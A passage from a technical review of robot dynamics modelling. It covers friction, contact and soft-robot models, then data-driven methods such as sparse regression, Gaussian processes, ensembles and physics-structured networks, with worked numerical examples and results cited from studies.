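C_H T_H' = K_LH (T_L − T_H) − K_HE (T_H − T_E)

T_L, T_H and T_E are the temperatures of the lubricant, the housing and the surroundings, C_L and C_H are heat capacities, the K's are heat-transfer coefficients, and θ' is the motor speed. Temperature estimates corrected with a cheap sensor on the housing were off by 1.3 K on average for a large gearbox without a load. If friction changes steadily with temperature, this error changes the friction parameters by only one or two per cent.

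*Learning-based adaption of robotic friction models* (2023) describes friction in harmonic drives, compact gears common in robot arms, as dependent on the torque the gear carries as well as on temperature. Much of that torque comes from gravity, so friction changes with the arm's pose. The paper uses an extension of the LuGre model, which treats the rubbing surfaces as if they were covered in tiny bristles. The bristles bend before the surfaces slip, and their average deflection is another state that no sensor measures.

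A rough friction model can be worse than none, because cancelling friction inaccurately can destabilise a robot. Suppose the arm's joint has 0.5 N·m of Coulomb friction and the controller adds 0.6 N·m to cancel it. The extra 0.1 N·m pushes the arm in the direction it is already moving, which adds energy to the motion. Near standstill, sensor noise can also make the compensating torque switch back and forth. In *Sensorless Four-Channel Control Architecture Using Inverse Dynamics Modeling for Human-Scale Bilateral Teleoperation* (2026), several friction models gave unsatisfactory compensation and often led to instability, so the final controller compensated only for viscous friction. Oaki and colleagues also kept only viscous friction. Adding Coulomb terms improved their predictions by at most 0.9%, and they were concerned that the coefficients would reflect delays and sensor errors unrelated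 to friction.

Gears also bend. If θ is the motor's angle after the gear reduction, J the motor's inertia seen through the gear and k_s the gear's stiffness, then without friction the arm obeys

I q'' + m g l sin(q) = k_s (θ − q)

J θ'' = τ − k_s (θ − q)

The state now has four variables instead of two. With the 1 kg load and a stiffness of 1,000 N·m per radian, gravity twists the gear by 0.28 degrees when the arm is horizontal. That lowers the end of the 0.5 m rod by about 2.5 mm, which an angle sensor on the motor doesn't detect. Gears also have *backlash*, a gap between their teeth. When the motor reverses, it briefly turns without moving the arm, so the arm's response depends on which side of the gap the teeth are touching. Oaki and colleagues traced a resonance near 100 Hz in one joint to backlash and left it out of their robot model.

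*UKF-Based Sensor Fusion for Joint-Torque Sensorless Humanoid Robots* (2024) lists flexibility, friction, hysteresis and small errors in the transmitted angle as the main imperfections of harmonic drives. Friction is the largest source of loss, so estimating joint torque directly from motor current gives poor results.

The motor itself responds late. A simple model of this lag is

τ' = (u − τ) / T_m

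where u is the commanded torque and T_m sets how quickly the real torque follows. In a hydraulic actuator, the valve controls the flow of oil, and force develops only as the pressure builds. The torque or pressure then becomes part of the state. A sensor can measure it, but a model that treats the command as the torque still has a structural error. Delays in electronics add to the lag. In the joint that Oaki and colleagues examined, the total dead time was about 1.5 ms, mostly from reading the sensors, sending commands and holding each command until the next.

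### Contact

When a joint moves freely, its equation of motion is mostly right, and the missing effects are corrections to it. Contact adds forces that can appear or vanish within a millisecond. *Contact Models in Robotics* (Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues, 2023) describes the three laws that govern contact between rigid bodies.

**No penetration.** Let d be the gap between two surfaces and f_n the force pressing them apart. Then

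d ≥ 0, f_n ≥ 0 and d f_n = 0

The surfaces cannot overlap or pull on each other, and they exert no force across a gap. This is the *Signorini condition*.

**Coulomb friction.** The sideways friction force f_t has a limit proportional to the normal force:

|f_t| ≤ μ f_n

where μ is the friction coefficient. In three dimensions, the allowed forces form a cone.

**Maximum dissipation.** When the surfaces slide, friction takes its largest allowed value and points directly against the sliding velocity.

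A 1 kg block on a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.4 stays still until a sideways push exceeds 3.9 N. If someone pushes it with 3 N, friction pushes back with 3 N. The friction on a resting block therefore depends on the push and can't be determined from the block's position and velocity alone.

A simulator must work out whether each contact sticks, slides or separates at the same time as it calculates the forces. Four feet allow 81 combinations of these states. The forces also may not be unique. If a rigid table stands on four legs, many ways of sharing its weight among them produce the same motion. The three laws together form a *nonlinear complementarity problem* (NCP), which is hard to solve because it is not convex.

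Speed matters because training a policy can take billions of simulator steps, and some MPC controllers replan about 1,000 times per second. Many simulators therefore relax at least one law:

| Contact model | What it changes | Effect on a sliding object | Used in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear complementarity | Replaces the friction cone with a pyramid | Drifts sideways | ODE, PhysX, DART |
| Cone complementarity | Allows a normal force as the surfaces separate | Floats or bounces slightly | MuJoCo, recent Drake |
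| RaiSim's model | Lets friction point partly away from the direction opposite to sliding | Loses too little energy | RaiSim |
| Full NCP | Keeps all three laws | Closely matches the expected energy loss | Some research simulators |

The floating distance in the cone model is the time step times the friction coefficient μ times the sliding speed. For a block sliding at 1 m/s with μ = 0.4 and a 1 ms step, it is 0.4 mm. A smaller step reduces the error but takes more computation. MuJoCo also softens every contact. Le Lidec and colleagues argue that the amount of softening has no physical justification and serves to make the calculation easier.

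To compare the main contact methods fairly, one study implemented them all in the same program. When a 1,000 kg cube rested on a 1 g cube, methods that solve one contact at a time failed to converge, while methods that solve all contacts together handled the case. The study also simulated a small quadruped, Solo-12, under model predictive control. On flat ground with a friction coefficient (μ) of 0.9, the choice of contact model hardly changed the robot's speed. On bumpy ground with μ = 0.3, its speeds under the RaiSim and cone models differed substantially from its speed under the full nonlinear complementarity problem (NCP), although the NCP solver sometimes failed to converge on that ground. The comparison shows that the contact model can change a controller's behaviour, but not which simulation would best match a real robot.

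In *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts*, Acosta, Yang and Posa (2021) compared simulators with 550 recorded tosses of a 10 cm acrylic cube onto a wooden table. For each simulator, they searched for the friction, stiffness and damping values that best reproduced the tosses, starting each simulation from the cube's measured state. The errors below are averages over the tosses used for the fit, so they are close to the lowest that tuning these values could produce.

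| Simulator | Position error (% of cube width) | Rotation error | Fitted friction coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drake | 13.5 | 16.5° | 0.10 |
| MuJoCo | 25.1 | 21.7° | 0.22 |
| Bullet | 14.9 | 16.5° | 0.36 |

The version of Drake in this test treated contact as a stiff spring and damper, unlike the cone model in the previous table. The rotation errors had standard deviations of about 20 degrees, larger than the average errors for Drake and Bullet. Drake and Bullet usually reproduced the motion well, but their cubes bounced too little. Occasionally a simulated cube slid where the real one had bounced and came to rest on a different face. MuJoCo's contacts were too soft and lasted too long, and no single setting fixed this for all the tosses.

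Friction coefficients fitted in different simulators for the same cube and table range from about half to twice the real value, which a tilt test measured as 0.18. Acosta and colleagues suggest that each simulator may need a different value to compensate for effects its contact model leaves out. A parameter fitted in one simulator may therefore be wrong in another, or in the same simulator on a different task.

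Their second experiment used 22 landings by Cassie, a two-legged robot that they modelled with 16 joints. They simulated only 50 ms around each impact to limit the influence of other errors in the robot model. They also used the torques measured at the motors instead of the commanded torques, which removed the effect of actuator delay. Drake and MuJoCo closely reproduced the vertical motion of the pelvis. They left Bullet out of this test because it could not readily represent the inertia of Cassie's motors and gears.

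MuJoCo had a lower weighted error than Drake (30.0 against 38.0), but the two simulators used slightly different models of Cassie's legs. In both, the pelvis twisted too much when the robot landed on the backs of its feet. This is probably because a real foot touches the ground over a patch, which can resist twisting, while both simulators used contact points, which cannot provide that torque at any friction coefficient or stiffness.

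A wide range of contact settings simulated Cassie's landings almost equally well, and Acosta and colleagues conclude that extensive tuning is unnecessary. That may hold for similar landings, but Cassie's feet did not slip, so the recordings contained little information about the friction coefficient. A setting that works for these landings could still be wrong on a slippery floor.

### Soft robots

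Seven angles describe the shape of a rigid arm with seven joints. A soft arm can bend by a different amount at every point along its length, so its exact shape requires a continuous function, or infinitely many numbers. The soft arm's equations of motion are partial differential equations, which are difficult to use directly in a controller.

*Cosserat-rod* models describe a long, thin robot by its central axis. They assume that each cross-section keeps its shape while the axis bends, twists, stretches and shears. *Constant-curvature* models go further and treat the robot as a chain of circular arcs. In a plane, one bending angle q then describes each segment. For a single segment of length L, the tip is at

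x = L sin(q) / q and y = L (1 − cos(q)) / q

A 70 mm segment bent through 90 degrees in a circular arc has its tip about 45 mm forward and 45 mm to the side. Della Santina, Duriez and Rus (2021), in *Model Based Control of Soft Robots*, note that such arcs are exact at rest if only pure torques act along the robot. A weight hanging from the tip breaks that assumption because it makes the bending torque vary along the arm.

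More segments give a better approximation, but simulation time grows at least as fast as the square of the number of segments. When the whole volume deforms, engineers can divide the body into a mesh instead. An accurate mesh may need several thousand points with three coordinates each, far too many for most controllers. Engineers can compress the model to a few dozen variables by keeping only its slowest or most common deformations.

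These approximations still leave out properties of the material. *Hysteresis-Aware Neural Network Modeling and Whole-Body Reinforcement Learning Control of Soft Robots* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2025) points out that conventional models often assume uniform material and air chambers that do not affect each other, which is rarely true. The researchers built a 70 mm silicone arm with three air chambers and waited three seconds after each pressure change for the arm to settle. The tip still came to rest in different places at the same pressure, depending on whether the chambers had been inflating or deflating. The largest difference was 3.4% of the arm's length, or about 2.4 mm.

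This dependence on past inputs is called *hysteresis*. Modeling the arm with more segments would not capture it, because the model would still lack the material's history. Stölzle (2025), in *Safe Control of Soft Robots*, adds that physics-based models often give a poor description of how actuators and outside forces deform the body, which limits the controllers built on them.

Della Santina and colleagues are more optimistic. They argue that once an engineer has reduced the robot to a finite set of variables q, its equation closely resembles that of a rigid robot:

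M(q) q'' + C(q, q') q' + G(q) + D(q) q' + K(q) = A(q) τ

G is gravity, D is damping, K is the elastic force, and A describes how the actuators act on the shape. Much of the theory for controlling rigid robots therefore carries over. If there is one actuator for each variable and A is the identity matrix, a controller can hold a target shape q_d with

τ = K(q_d) + G(q_d) + α (q_d − q) − β q'

The first two terms balance elasticity and gravity at the target, and the last two act as an added spring and damper. The target is stable if there is some damping and the combined stiffness from elasticity, gravity and the gain α is positive.

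Their example segment weighs 0.5 kg, is 25 cm long and has an elastic stiffness of 0.05 N·m per radian. Near the straight position, gravity contributes a stiffness of m g L / 12, or about 0.10 N·m per radian. If the segment hangs down, both effects pull it straight and it needs no feedback. If it points up, gravity bends it more strongly than elasticity straightens it, so the controller needs a feedback gain α above about 0.05 N·m per radian. A soft body can thus be easier to hold in place than a rigid one, because its elasticity and damping help stabilize it.

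The argument is strongest for slow motions of robots that have enough actuators. A real soft robot always has more ways to deform than actuators, so it cannot hold some target shapes. Raising the gains can also make the robot stiff, which defeats the purpose of building it from soft material. Della Santina and colleagues acknowledge these limits and say that model-based research has paid little attention to contact with unstructured surroundings.

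They treat hysteresis as a flaw that better technology should overcome, not as an essential feature of soft robots. But existing materials do have hysteresis, and the equation above leaves it out. At rest, the equation reduces to K(q) + G(q) = A(q) τ. If the arm is stiff enough and A is constant, this has only one solution for each pressure, so it cannot reproduce the two resting positions that Chen and colleagues measured. Their model takes the direction of each pressure change as an extra input, so it can distinguish inflation from deflation, but not a small inflation from a large one that ends at the same pressure.

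## How is a dynamics model learned from data?

Learning a model does not have to mean discarding the physics. Most methods fit a model of the form

f̂(x, u) = f_n(x, u) + f_l(x, u)

where x is the state, u the command, f_n the nominal model and f_l the part that the data determine. Schoellig and colleagues use this form throughout their treatment of dynamics learning. With a physics-based f_n, the learned part is a *residual model*, and its training data are the differences between the robot's measured motion and the nominal prediction. Setting f_n to zero gives a purely learned model. An inverse model can have the same structure, with torques in place of next states.

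### Fitting the arm's friction

Suppose the nominal model of the single-joint arm has the right inertia and gravity but no friction. An engineer moves the arm at 0.5, 1 and 2 rad/s and subtracts the nominal torque from the measured torque. The unexplained torques are 0.35, 0.45 and 0.65 N·m. A reasonable correction combines Coulomb and viscous friction:

r = τ_C sgn(q') + b q'

This is a weighted sum of two *basis functions*, sgn(q') and q', which the engineer chooses in advance. The data only have to supply the weights τ_C and b. Put the values of the basis functions in a matrix Φ, with one column per sample, and the unexplained torques in a row Γ. The least-squares formula used earlier for rigid-body parameters then becomes

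Θ = Γ Φᵀ (Φ Φᵀ)⁻¹

For the arm, the rows of Φ are (1, 1, 1) and (0.5, 1, 2), so Φ Φᵀ has rows (3, 3.5) and (3.5, 5.25), and Γ Φᵀ is the row (1.45, 1.925). The solution is τ_C = 0.25 N·m and b = 0.2 N·m·s, which reproduces all three torques exactly.

If the engineer leaves out the sign function and fits a straight line, c + b q', the fit returns the same two numbers, again with zero error, because every recorded speed is positive and sgn(q') is always 1. But at −1 rad/s, the first model predicts −0.45 N·m and the straight line predicts +0.05 N·m. The straight line's prediction is off by 0.5 N·m and has the wrong sign, and no test on the recorded data could have revealed this.

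### Sparse regression

When the effects are more complicated, the engineer may not know which basis functions to use. *SINDy*, short for sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics, starts with a long list of candidate functions and removes most of them. In its basic version, it fits all the weights by least squares, sets the small ones to zero, refits the rest, and repeats until the list stops changing. The fit uses measured states, commands and usually the states' rates of change. The result is a short equation that an engineer can read and compare with known physics.

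Each fit takes little computation, but the list of candidate terms can grow quickly with the number of variables. The arm has two state variables and one command, which give 20 polynomial terms up to the third degree. A seven-joint arm has 14 state variables and seven commands, which give 2,024 terms.

SINDy fails when the list lacks the right function. To capture the Stribeck friction curve, for example, the list would have to include exponentials for several guessed values of the speed v_S. SINDy also has trouble when two candidates look alike in the data. On the three friction measurements above, a constant and sgn(q') are identical, and preferring short equations does not help choose between them.

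### Koopman models

A *Koopman model* describes a nonlinear plant with linear equations by adding coordinates. Consider a plant with two state variables:

x₁ → 0.9 x₁

x₂ → 0.5 x₂ + x₁²

where each arrow points to the value one step later. The square makes the plant nonlinear. Now add a third coordinate, z = x₁². It changes from z to 0.81 z at each step, and x₂ changes to 0.5 x₂ + z, so all three coordinates follow linear equations.

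In general, the engineer chooses a list of functions ψ(x), or trains a network to produce them, and then fits matrices A and B in

ψ(x_{t+1}) ≈ A ψ(x_t) + B u_t

With fixed functions, fitting the model is again a least-squares problem. The linear model simplifies control because LQR applies to it directly, and MPC with a quadratic cost and linear limits becomes a convex problem that a computer can solve quickly and reliably.

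Few robots fit this form exactly. For the arm, the rate of change of sin(q) is q' cos(q), which needs its own coordinate. The rate of change of that coordinate contains q'² sin(q), which needs another, and so on. The engineer has to stop somewhere and accept an error. Commands can also break the linear form. If x₁ becomes 0.9 x₁ + u in the example, its square becomes 0.81 z + 1.8 x₁u + u², which contains a term where the command multiplies the state. Adding coordinates can reduce these errors, but it makes the model larger and easier to overfit.

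### Neural networks

A *feedforward network* learns its own basis functions. Each hidden layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector, and applies a simple nonlinear function such as tanh. The last layer omits the nonlinear function. For the arm, a forward model with three inputs (angle, velocity and torque), two hidden layers of 64 units and two outputs has 4,546 adjustable numbers, compared with three in the physics equation.

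Training adjusts the network's weights by gradient descent to reduce the squared prediction error. There is no closed-form solution, and training from different starting weights gives different networks. *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* (Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues, 2021) describes two common choices that improve the fit.

The first is to predict the change in the state instead of the next state:

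x̂_{t+1} = x_t + Δt f(x_t, u_t)

where Δt is the time step. Over 0.01 s, the falling arm of the first section moves by about a tenth of a degree. A network that simply copied its input would therefore look accurate, although it would have learned nothing about the dynamics.

Scaling the errors keeps training from concentrating on the variables with the largest numerical values. For example, joint velocities are often about ten times as large as joint positions in their respective units, so a 1% error in velocity adds a hundred times as much to the squared error as a 1% error in position. Dividing each squared error by the variance of that variable in the data removes the imbalance. The training loss can also add up errors over several predicted steps.

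A network can represent almost any smooth function, so no one has to supply the right equation in advance. However, it needs more data and behaves unpredictably away from that data. For example, training its 4,546 parameters does not ensure that the modelled friction changes sign with velocity unless the recordings include motion in both directions.

### Networks with memory

A feedforward network cannot keep track of an unmeasured internal state such as gearbox temperature. One remedy is to include several past measurements and commands in the input. A *recurrent network* instead carries a vector h from step to step:

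h_{t+1} = g(h_t, x_t, u_t)

and predicts the motion from h. Training fits both g and the prediction, and h can come to represent quantities such as temperature, the twist of a gear or the recent history of a soft material.

Training is slower because the computer must work through each sequence in order. When the trained network is used, it needs a series of measurements before h becomes meaningful. The training sequences must also be long enough to show the effect. For example, recordings cut into five-second pieces contain almost no information about how a gearbox warms up over an hour.

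*Latent-state models* are used when a robot's sensors do not measure the state directly. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels contains 12,288 numbers, but it may show an arm with only two state variables. An encoder network compresses the image into a short vector, a second network predicts how that vector will change given a command, and a decoder uses the vector to reconstruct the image or predict the reward. The three networks are usually trained together. The dynamics network is often recurrent because a single image does not show how fast the arm is moving.

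The compressed variables have no fixed physical meaning, so an engineer cannot easily add a nominal model or read a joint limit from them. Reconstructing images can also use up the network's capacity on a moving background unrelated to the robot.

Memory may help even when the full state is available. Lutter and colleagues trained feedforward models on about five hours of data from a simulated humanoid, and none was good enough for planning. The only model they knew of that produced stable rollouts for the humanoid was DreamerV2, which has a recurrent latent state. But DreamerV2 also used far more data and kept collecting it during training, so its success may not be due to the latent state alone.

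### Gaussian processes

A *Gaussian process* predicts a value and an uncertainty. The engineer chooses a *kernel* κ(z, z'), a function that sets how strongly the model's outputs at two inputs should resemble each other. Here z contains the state and the command. For a new input z, the predicted correction has mean and variance

μ(z) = kᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ γ

s²(z) = κ(z, z) − kᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k

The vector γ holds the measured corrections, k holds the kernel values between z and each training input, and K holds the kernel values between all pairs of training inputs. The measurement noise has variance σ². The mean is a weighted combination of past measurements, in which those taken at inputs similar to z usually matter most. The variance is κ(z, z) before any data is collected and shrinks where there is data nearby.

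The kernel 0.25 exp(−(v − v')²/2), where v and v' are joint speeds, encodes the assumption that friction torques of around 0.5 N·m are typical and vary smoothly over about 1 rad/s. With this kernel and measurement noise of 0.05 N·m, the model fitted to the three friction measurements predicts 0.45 ± 0.05 N·m at 1 rad/s and 0.10 ± 0.44 N·m at −1 rad/s, where the ranges are one standard deviation. The second mean is as poor as the straight line's prediction, but the wide range is a reason for a controller not to rely on it.

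A Gaussian process's uncertainty depends on its kernel, as Schoellig and colleagues illustrate with a car on a wavy road. They left a gap in the height measurements and compared a Gaussian process with *Bayesian linear regression*, which is least squares with a probability distribution over the weights. With periodic basis functions that matched the road, the regression predicted the height correctly across the gap. The Gaussian process did not need those functions, but its uncertainty grew in the gap. Either method could be wrong and overconfident if its basis functions or kernel settings were poorly chosen.

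The main practical limit of a Gaussian process is the size of the matrix K, which has one row and one column per sample. The computation needed for training grows with the cube of the number of samples, so ten times as much data takes about a thousand times as much computation. A robot that records 500 samples per second collects 100,000 in 200 seconds. K would then have ten billion entries and fill about 80 GB in double precision. Engineers therefore keep a representative subset of the data or use approximations. A Gaussian process also predicts only one step at a time. A rollout has to feed each uncertain prediction back into the model, which usually requires a further approximation.

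### Ensembles

An *ensemble* gives neural networks a similar kind of uncertainty estimate. The engineer trains several networks on the same task, each with different starting weights and with the data in a different order. Some versions also give each network a different random sample of the data. For L networks f₁ to f_L, the prediction and its uncertainty are

μ(x, u) = (1/L) Σ f_i(x, u)

σ²(x, u) = the variance of f₁(x, u), …, f_L(x, u)

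Where there is plenty of data, training pulls the networks in an ensemble towards the same prediction. Elsewhere, their predictions depend more on the starting weights and tend to spread out, so the disagreement between them measures a lack of data. Each network can also output a variance with its prediction to describe random noise in the plant.

The computation needed for training and prediction grows in proportion to the number of networks, and Lutter and colleagues found little benefit from using more than five. The networks can agree and still be wrong, because similar networks trained on the same data can share an error. For example, all five could wrongly extend the friction line to +0.05 N·m at −1 rad/s.

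### Building mechanics into a network

A network can also have mechanics built into its structure. *Deep Lagrangian Networks*, which Lutter and Peters (2021), in *Combining Physics and Deep Learning to learn Continuous-Time Dynamics Models*, describe in detail, use one network for the mass matrix M(q) and another for the potential energy V(q). The difference between kinetic and potential energy is the *Lagrangian*:

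ℒ = ½ q'ᵀ M(q) q' − V(q)

Lagrangian mechanics then gives the torque:

τ = M q'' + M' q' − ½ ∂(q'ᵀ M q')/∂q + ∂V/∂q

where M' is the rate at which M changes as the robot moves. The second and third terms are the Coriolis and centrifugal torques, and the last is gravity. Nobody has to measure the energies. Training compares the calculated torque with the measured one and adjusts both networks. For the single-joint arm, the first network should settle on a constant 0.25 kg·m² and the second on −m g l cos(q), plus any constant.

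To keep M positive definite, the network outputs a triangular matrix L with a positive diagonal, and the model calculates

M = L Lᵀ + ε I

with a small positive ε. Whatever the weights, this M cannot have the fault that Oaki and colleagues found in many of their least-squares fits.

Each part of the structure excludes a particular kind of wrong prediction:

| Constraint | What it rules out |
|---|---|
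| M(q) is positive definite | A push that accelerates the robot backwards |
| The Coriolis and centrifugal torques come from M(q) | Velocity effects that create energy |
| The gravity torque is the slope of V(q) | Gaining energy from gravity by moving around a closed path |
| M and V depend only on position | Inertia or gravity that changes with speed |
| The forward and inverse models share M and V | A forward model that contradicts the inverse model |

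The same constraints rule out friction, so the engineer must add it as a separate term. Without it, the modelled robot conserves energy and swings forever when no torque is applied. Energy conservation also doesn't make the model safe outside its training data, where V(q) can take any shape and a steep false slope can accelerate the modelled robot indefinitely.

Gupta, Menda and colleagues (2020), in *Structured Mechanical Models for Robot Learning and Control*, add networks for the missing forces:

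M(q) q'' = B(q) u + F(q, q') − C(q, q') q' − ∂V/∂q

B(q) converts commands into joint forces, and F(q, q') covers friction and other losses. These terms make the model much more flexible. If training made M the identity matrix and V zero, F could represent any acceleration that depends on position and velocity. The remaining strict limit is that the command's effect must be proportional to u and independent of speed, so the model can't represent a motor that saturates or weakens as it spins faster.

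F can also add energy, which it is not meant to do. Lutter and Peters describe a variant that prevents this by using a positive definite damping matrix. They also recommend penalising large outputs from the added networks, which could otherwise produce the whole prediction and leave M and V meaningless. An engineer who already knows one part of the equation, such as the mass matrix, can use it in place of the corresponding network.

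In simulation, Gupta and colleagues' models had test errors at least ten times smaller than those of unconstrained networks, but each pass through the data took about five times as much processor time. The four simulated systems all had smooth dynamics. Contact is harder to include because the model needs the locations where the surfaces touch. In 2021, Lutter and Peters knew of no general method for robots with several contacts and complex shapes.

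Fitting torques also requires the acceleration q'', which most robots do not measure. Calculating it from joint angles amplifies noise. With a sample every 2 ms and independent angle errors of 0.0001 rad, the calculated acceleration has an error of about 61 rad/s², three times the acceleration of the arm as it falls from horizontal. Lutter and Peters smooth the signals after the experiment with filters that add no delay. Training on predicted positions and velocities instead avoids calculating accelerations.

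### What the recordings must contain

The choice of recorded motions can matter as much as the choice of model. In the friction example, testing the arm at 0.9, 1 and 1.1 rad/s instead of 0.5, 1 and 2 would make the error in b about 7.6 times as large for the same measurement noise, because the torques would barely differ. If the arm is tested at only one speed, Φ Φᵀ has no inverse, and the data determine only the sum of the two friction torques at that speed.

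Schoellig and colleagues list several criteria for choosing informative experiments. *D-optimality* minimises the volume of the region in which the parameters probably lie, and *A-optimality* minimises their average variance. Other criteria select the measurements that should most reduce uncertainty about the dynamics.

Some of these criteria depend on the assumed form of the model, so they can fail to favor tests that would reveal its faults. With the sign function in the model, a test at −2 rad/s adds the same terms to Φ Φᵀ as a test at +2 rad/s, so D-optimality and A-optimality rate the two tests equally. But only the test at −2 rad/s checks whether friction reverses with the direction of motion. Engineers therefore have good reason to include some motions that these criteria rate as redundant.

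### When feedback hides the plant

Much robot data comes from robots that are already under feedback control. Suppose the plant is x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t, and every recorded command came from the rule u_t = −K x_t. Substituting the rule gives

x_{t+1} = (A − BK) x_t

Now take any matrix D of the same size as B, and replace A with A + DK and B with B + D. Then

(A + DK) − (B + D)K = A − BK

so the new pair predicts exactly the same recordings. The data identify A − BK but never A and B separately, however long the robot runs. Random disturbances do not help, because the command still follows the state exactly. In the least-squares formula, the rows for u are combinations of the rows for x, and the inverse does not exist.

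A plant with one state variable shows why this is dangerous. Let the true values be A = 1.1 and B = 0.5, and let K = 1 during recording. The state shrinks to 0.6 of its value at each step. A model with A = 0.7 and B = 0.1 gives the same factor and fits the data perfectly. According to that model, K = 7 would bring the state to zero in one step. On the real plant, K = 7 multiplies the state by −2.4 at each step, so the closed loop is unstable.

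The number of undetermined directions is the number of state variables times the number of commands, as *Regret Lower Bounds for Learning Linear Quadratic Gaussian Systems* (2022) shows for optimal feedback with A and B both unknown. For the arm, two of the six entries in A and B remain undetermined. Neural networks have the same problem, because u + Kx is always zero in the recorded data. Adding any multiple of it to a network's prediction leaves the fit to that data unchanged but alters the predicted effect of every command other than −Kx.

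Adding small random variations to the command, as described earlier, solves this problem. *Identifiability of linear dynamic networks* (2016) confirms that a single feedback loop is identifiable when such an external signal enters at the plant's input. Recording data with different gains can also work. In the one-variable example, increasing K by 0.4, from 1 to 1.4, lowers the result from 0.6 to 0.4, so B must be 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5.

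Prior knowledge can replace the extra signal. If B is known, adding BK to the measured closed-loop matrix gives A. If A is known, the data give BK, from which B follows when K has full row rank, meaning that no command is a fixed combination of the others. *Logarithmic Regret for Nonlinear Control* (2025) lists both as sufficient conditions for the optimal controller to excite a linear plant persistently. An engineer may know B well from gear ratios and inertias, in which case less probing is needed.

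Some parameter changes are hidden because they leave A − BK the same, but the controller does not need to resolve them if they also leave the optimal gain the same, at least for small changes. According to *Controller Identifiability* (2026), the total extra cost of learning while operating grows logarithmically with time when this condition holds and in proportion to the square root of time when it does not.

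Feedback can bias an estimate even when the parameters are identifiable. Noise in one measurement affects the next command, so the two are not independent, and a regression may attribute part of the noise to the command. *Regression techniques for subspace-based black-box state-space system identification* (2013) explains that this biases most standard *subspace* methods, which build a linear model from commands and sensor readings without measuring the full state. Newer versions correct for the feedback and can perform similarly with or without it.

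### Letting the robot choose its experiments

A dynamics model can be learned through *passive learning*, which uses whatever data exists, or *active learning*, in which the learner chooses what to measure next. Taylor, Berrueta and Murphey (2021), in *Active Learning in Robotics*, note that in computational learning theory, active methods can almost always match passive ones with exponentially fewer samples. But that theory lets the learner request data directly, while a robot has to move to a state to measure it, using a model it is still learning.

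Zheng, Sukhija and colleagues tested this approach on soft robots in *Learning Soft Robotic Dynamics with Active Exploration* (2025). Their method, SoftAE, trains an ensemble of five networks and searches for a sequence of commands for which the networks' predictions differ most. The robot carries out the commands, and SoftAE adds the new data to the training set and retrains the networks. It uses no task reward until exploration is over.

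The planner is deliberately optimistic. For each predicted step, it uses

x_{t+1} = μ(x_t, u_t) + σ(x_t, u_t) η

and chooses η, within ±2 for each state variable, as well as the command. It can therefore aim for a strange posture that the average prediction says is out of reach, provided that the posture is plausible given the uncertainty. The real robot receives only the command.

The experiments compared SoftAE with random commands and with H-UCRL, a model-based method that collects data while learning a single task. On a simulated soft arm with 58 state variables and 12 torques, the squared prediction error of SoftAE's model was 4.6 times lower than that of the model trained on random data, and 14 times lower than that of H-UCRL's model. The test covered movements towards 500 targets across the workspace.

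Random commands did poorly because each one was independent of the last, so the pushes mostly cancelled and the arm stayed near its resting shape. Five times as much random data beat SoftAE's original result on a nearby target, but performance on a distant target levelled off well below SoftAE's. The comparison probably overstates SoftAE's advantage over undirected exploration in general, because the study did not test slowly varying random commands or the sums of sine waves that engineers use on rigid arms, which would cancel less.

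The researchers then ran SoftAE on a real silicone arm with six air chambers. It explored for 100 episodes of 200 steps, and a full run took about 6.5 hours. Using the learned model, the arm reached 20 random targets with an average tip error of 2 mm and a maximum of 4.7 mm, compared with a maximum of 49.4 mm for H-UCRL. On a single nearby target, all three methods performed about equally well, so the wider exploration helped mainly when the arm had to bend far from rest. The hardware results come from only three training runs per method.

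The team also tried a model-free method, soft actor-critic, on the same arm. It made no meaningful progress in 40,000 steps, or 12 hours, when trained to reach targets anywhere in the workspace. When trained on one fixed target, it did about as well as H-UCRL after 4,000 steps, although this result comes from a single run. A learned model therefore seems most valuable here when the robot must perform many tasks with the same limited data.

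SoftAE's optimistic planning mattered less than its search for disagreement. In the simulated arm, two simpler planners that also sought disagreement performed nearly as well as SoftAE when large commands carried no penalty. With a moderate penalty, the simpler planners made only small movements, while SoftAE kept exploring. SoftAE also treats every reachable state as equally worth learning. Zheng and colleagues expect this to become inefficient for robots with many more state variables, where most postures may be irrelevant to any useful task.

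## Do learned models predict robot motion better than physics-based ones?

Learned models usually predict measured robot motion more accurately than models that contain only physics, as long as the test resembles the training data. The most accurate learned models often keep some physics and use a neural network for the rest. How much more accurate they are depends heavily on how good the physics baseline was and whether the test included unfamiliar motions.

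### Quadrotors at high speed

The simplest quadrotor model sets each propeller's thrust to c Ω², where Ω is the propeller speed and c is a constant measured on a test stand. This works near hover, but it doesn't account for the drone's motion through the air.

A rotor produces thrust by pushing air through itself. The speed v_i that it adds to the air is related to the thrust T by

T = 2 ρ A v_i √(v_h² + (v_v − v_i)²)

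where ρ is the air density, A the area of the rotor disc, and v_h and v_v the horizontal and vertical speeds of the oncoming air. Take a 752 g drone with four 5-inch propellers. To hover, each rotor must supply 1.84 N, which gives a v_i of about 7.8 m/s. At a flight speed of 18 m/s, the oncoming air is more than twice as fast as that. If it arrives horizontally, the same thrust requires a v_i of only 3.3 m/s. The blades then meet the air at a different angle, so the same propeller speed no longer gives the same thrust. Drag also grows, and each blade produces more lift while it moves forwards than while it moves back.

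*Blade-element-momentum theory* (BEM) accounts for these effects. It adds up the lift and drag along each blade and finds the v_i that makes the total thrust match the formula above. However, it treats each rotor separately, so it omits the air that one rotor blows onto another or onto the frame.

Bauersfeld, Kaufmann and colleagues (2021), in *NeuroBEM*, trained a network to predict the force and torque that blade element momentum (BEM) theory misses. The airflow around the drone is an unmeasured state, so they gave the network the last 50 ms of velocities and motor speeds. Their data came from 96 real flights of the 752 g drone, totaling 75 minutes and reaching 65 km/h (18 m/s). They split the data into 70% for training, 20% for validation and 10% for testing, each covering the full range of speeds. They also trained the models on slow flight alone and tested them on the full range.

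| Model | Force error (N), trained at all speeds | Force error (N), trained only up to 5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic thrust | 1.486 | – |
| BEM | 0.982 | – |
| Fitted polynomials | 0.606 | 4.011 |
| Network alone | 0.438 | 1.194 |
| Quadratic thrust + network | 0.458 | 0.817 |
| BEM + network | 0.335 | 0.549 |

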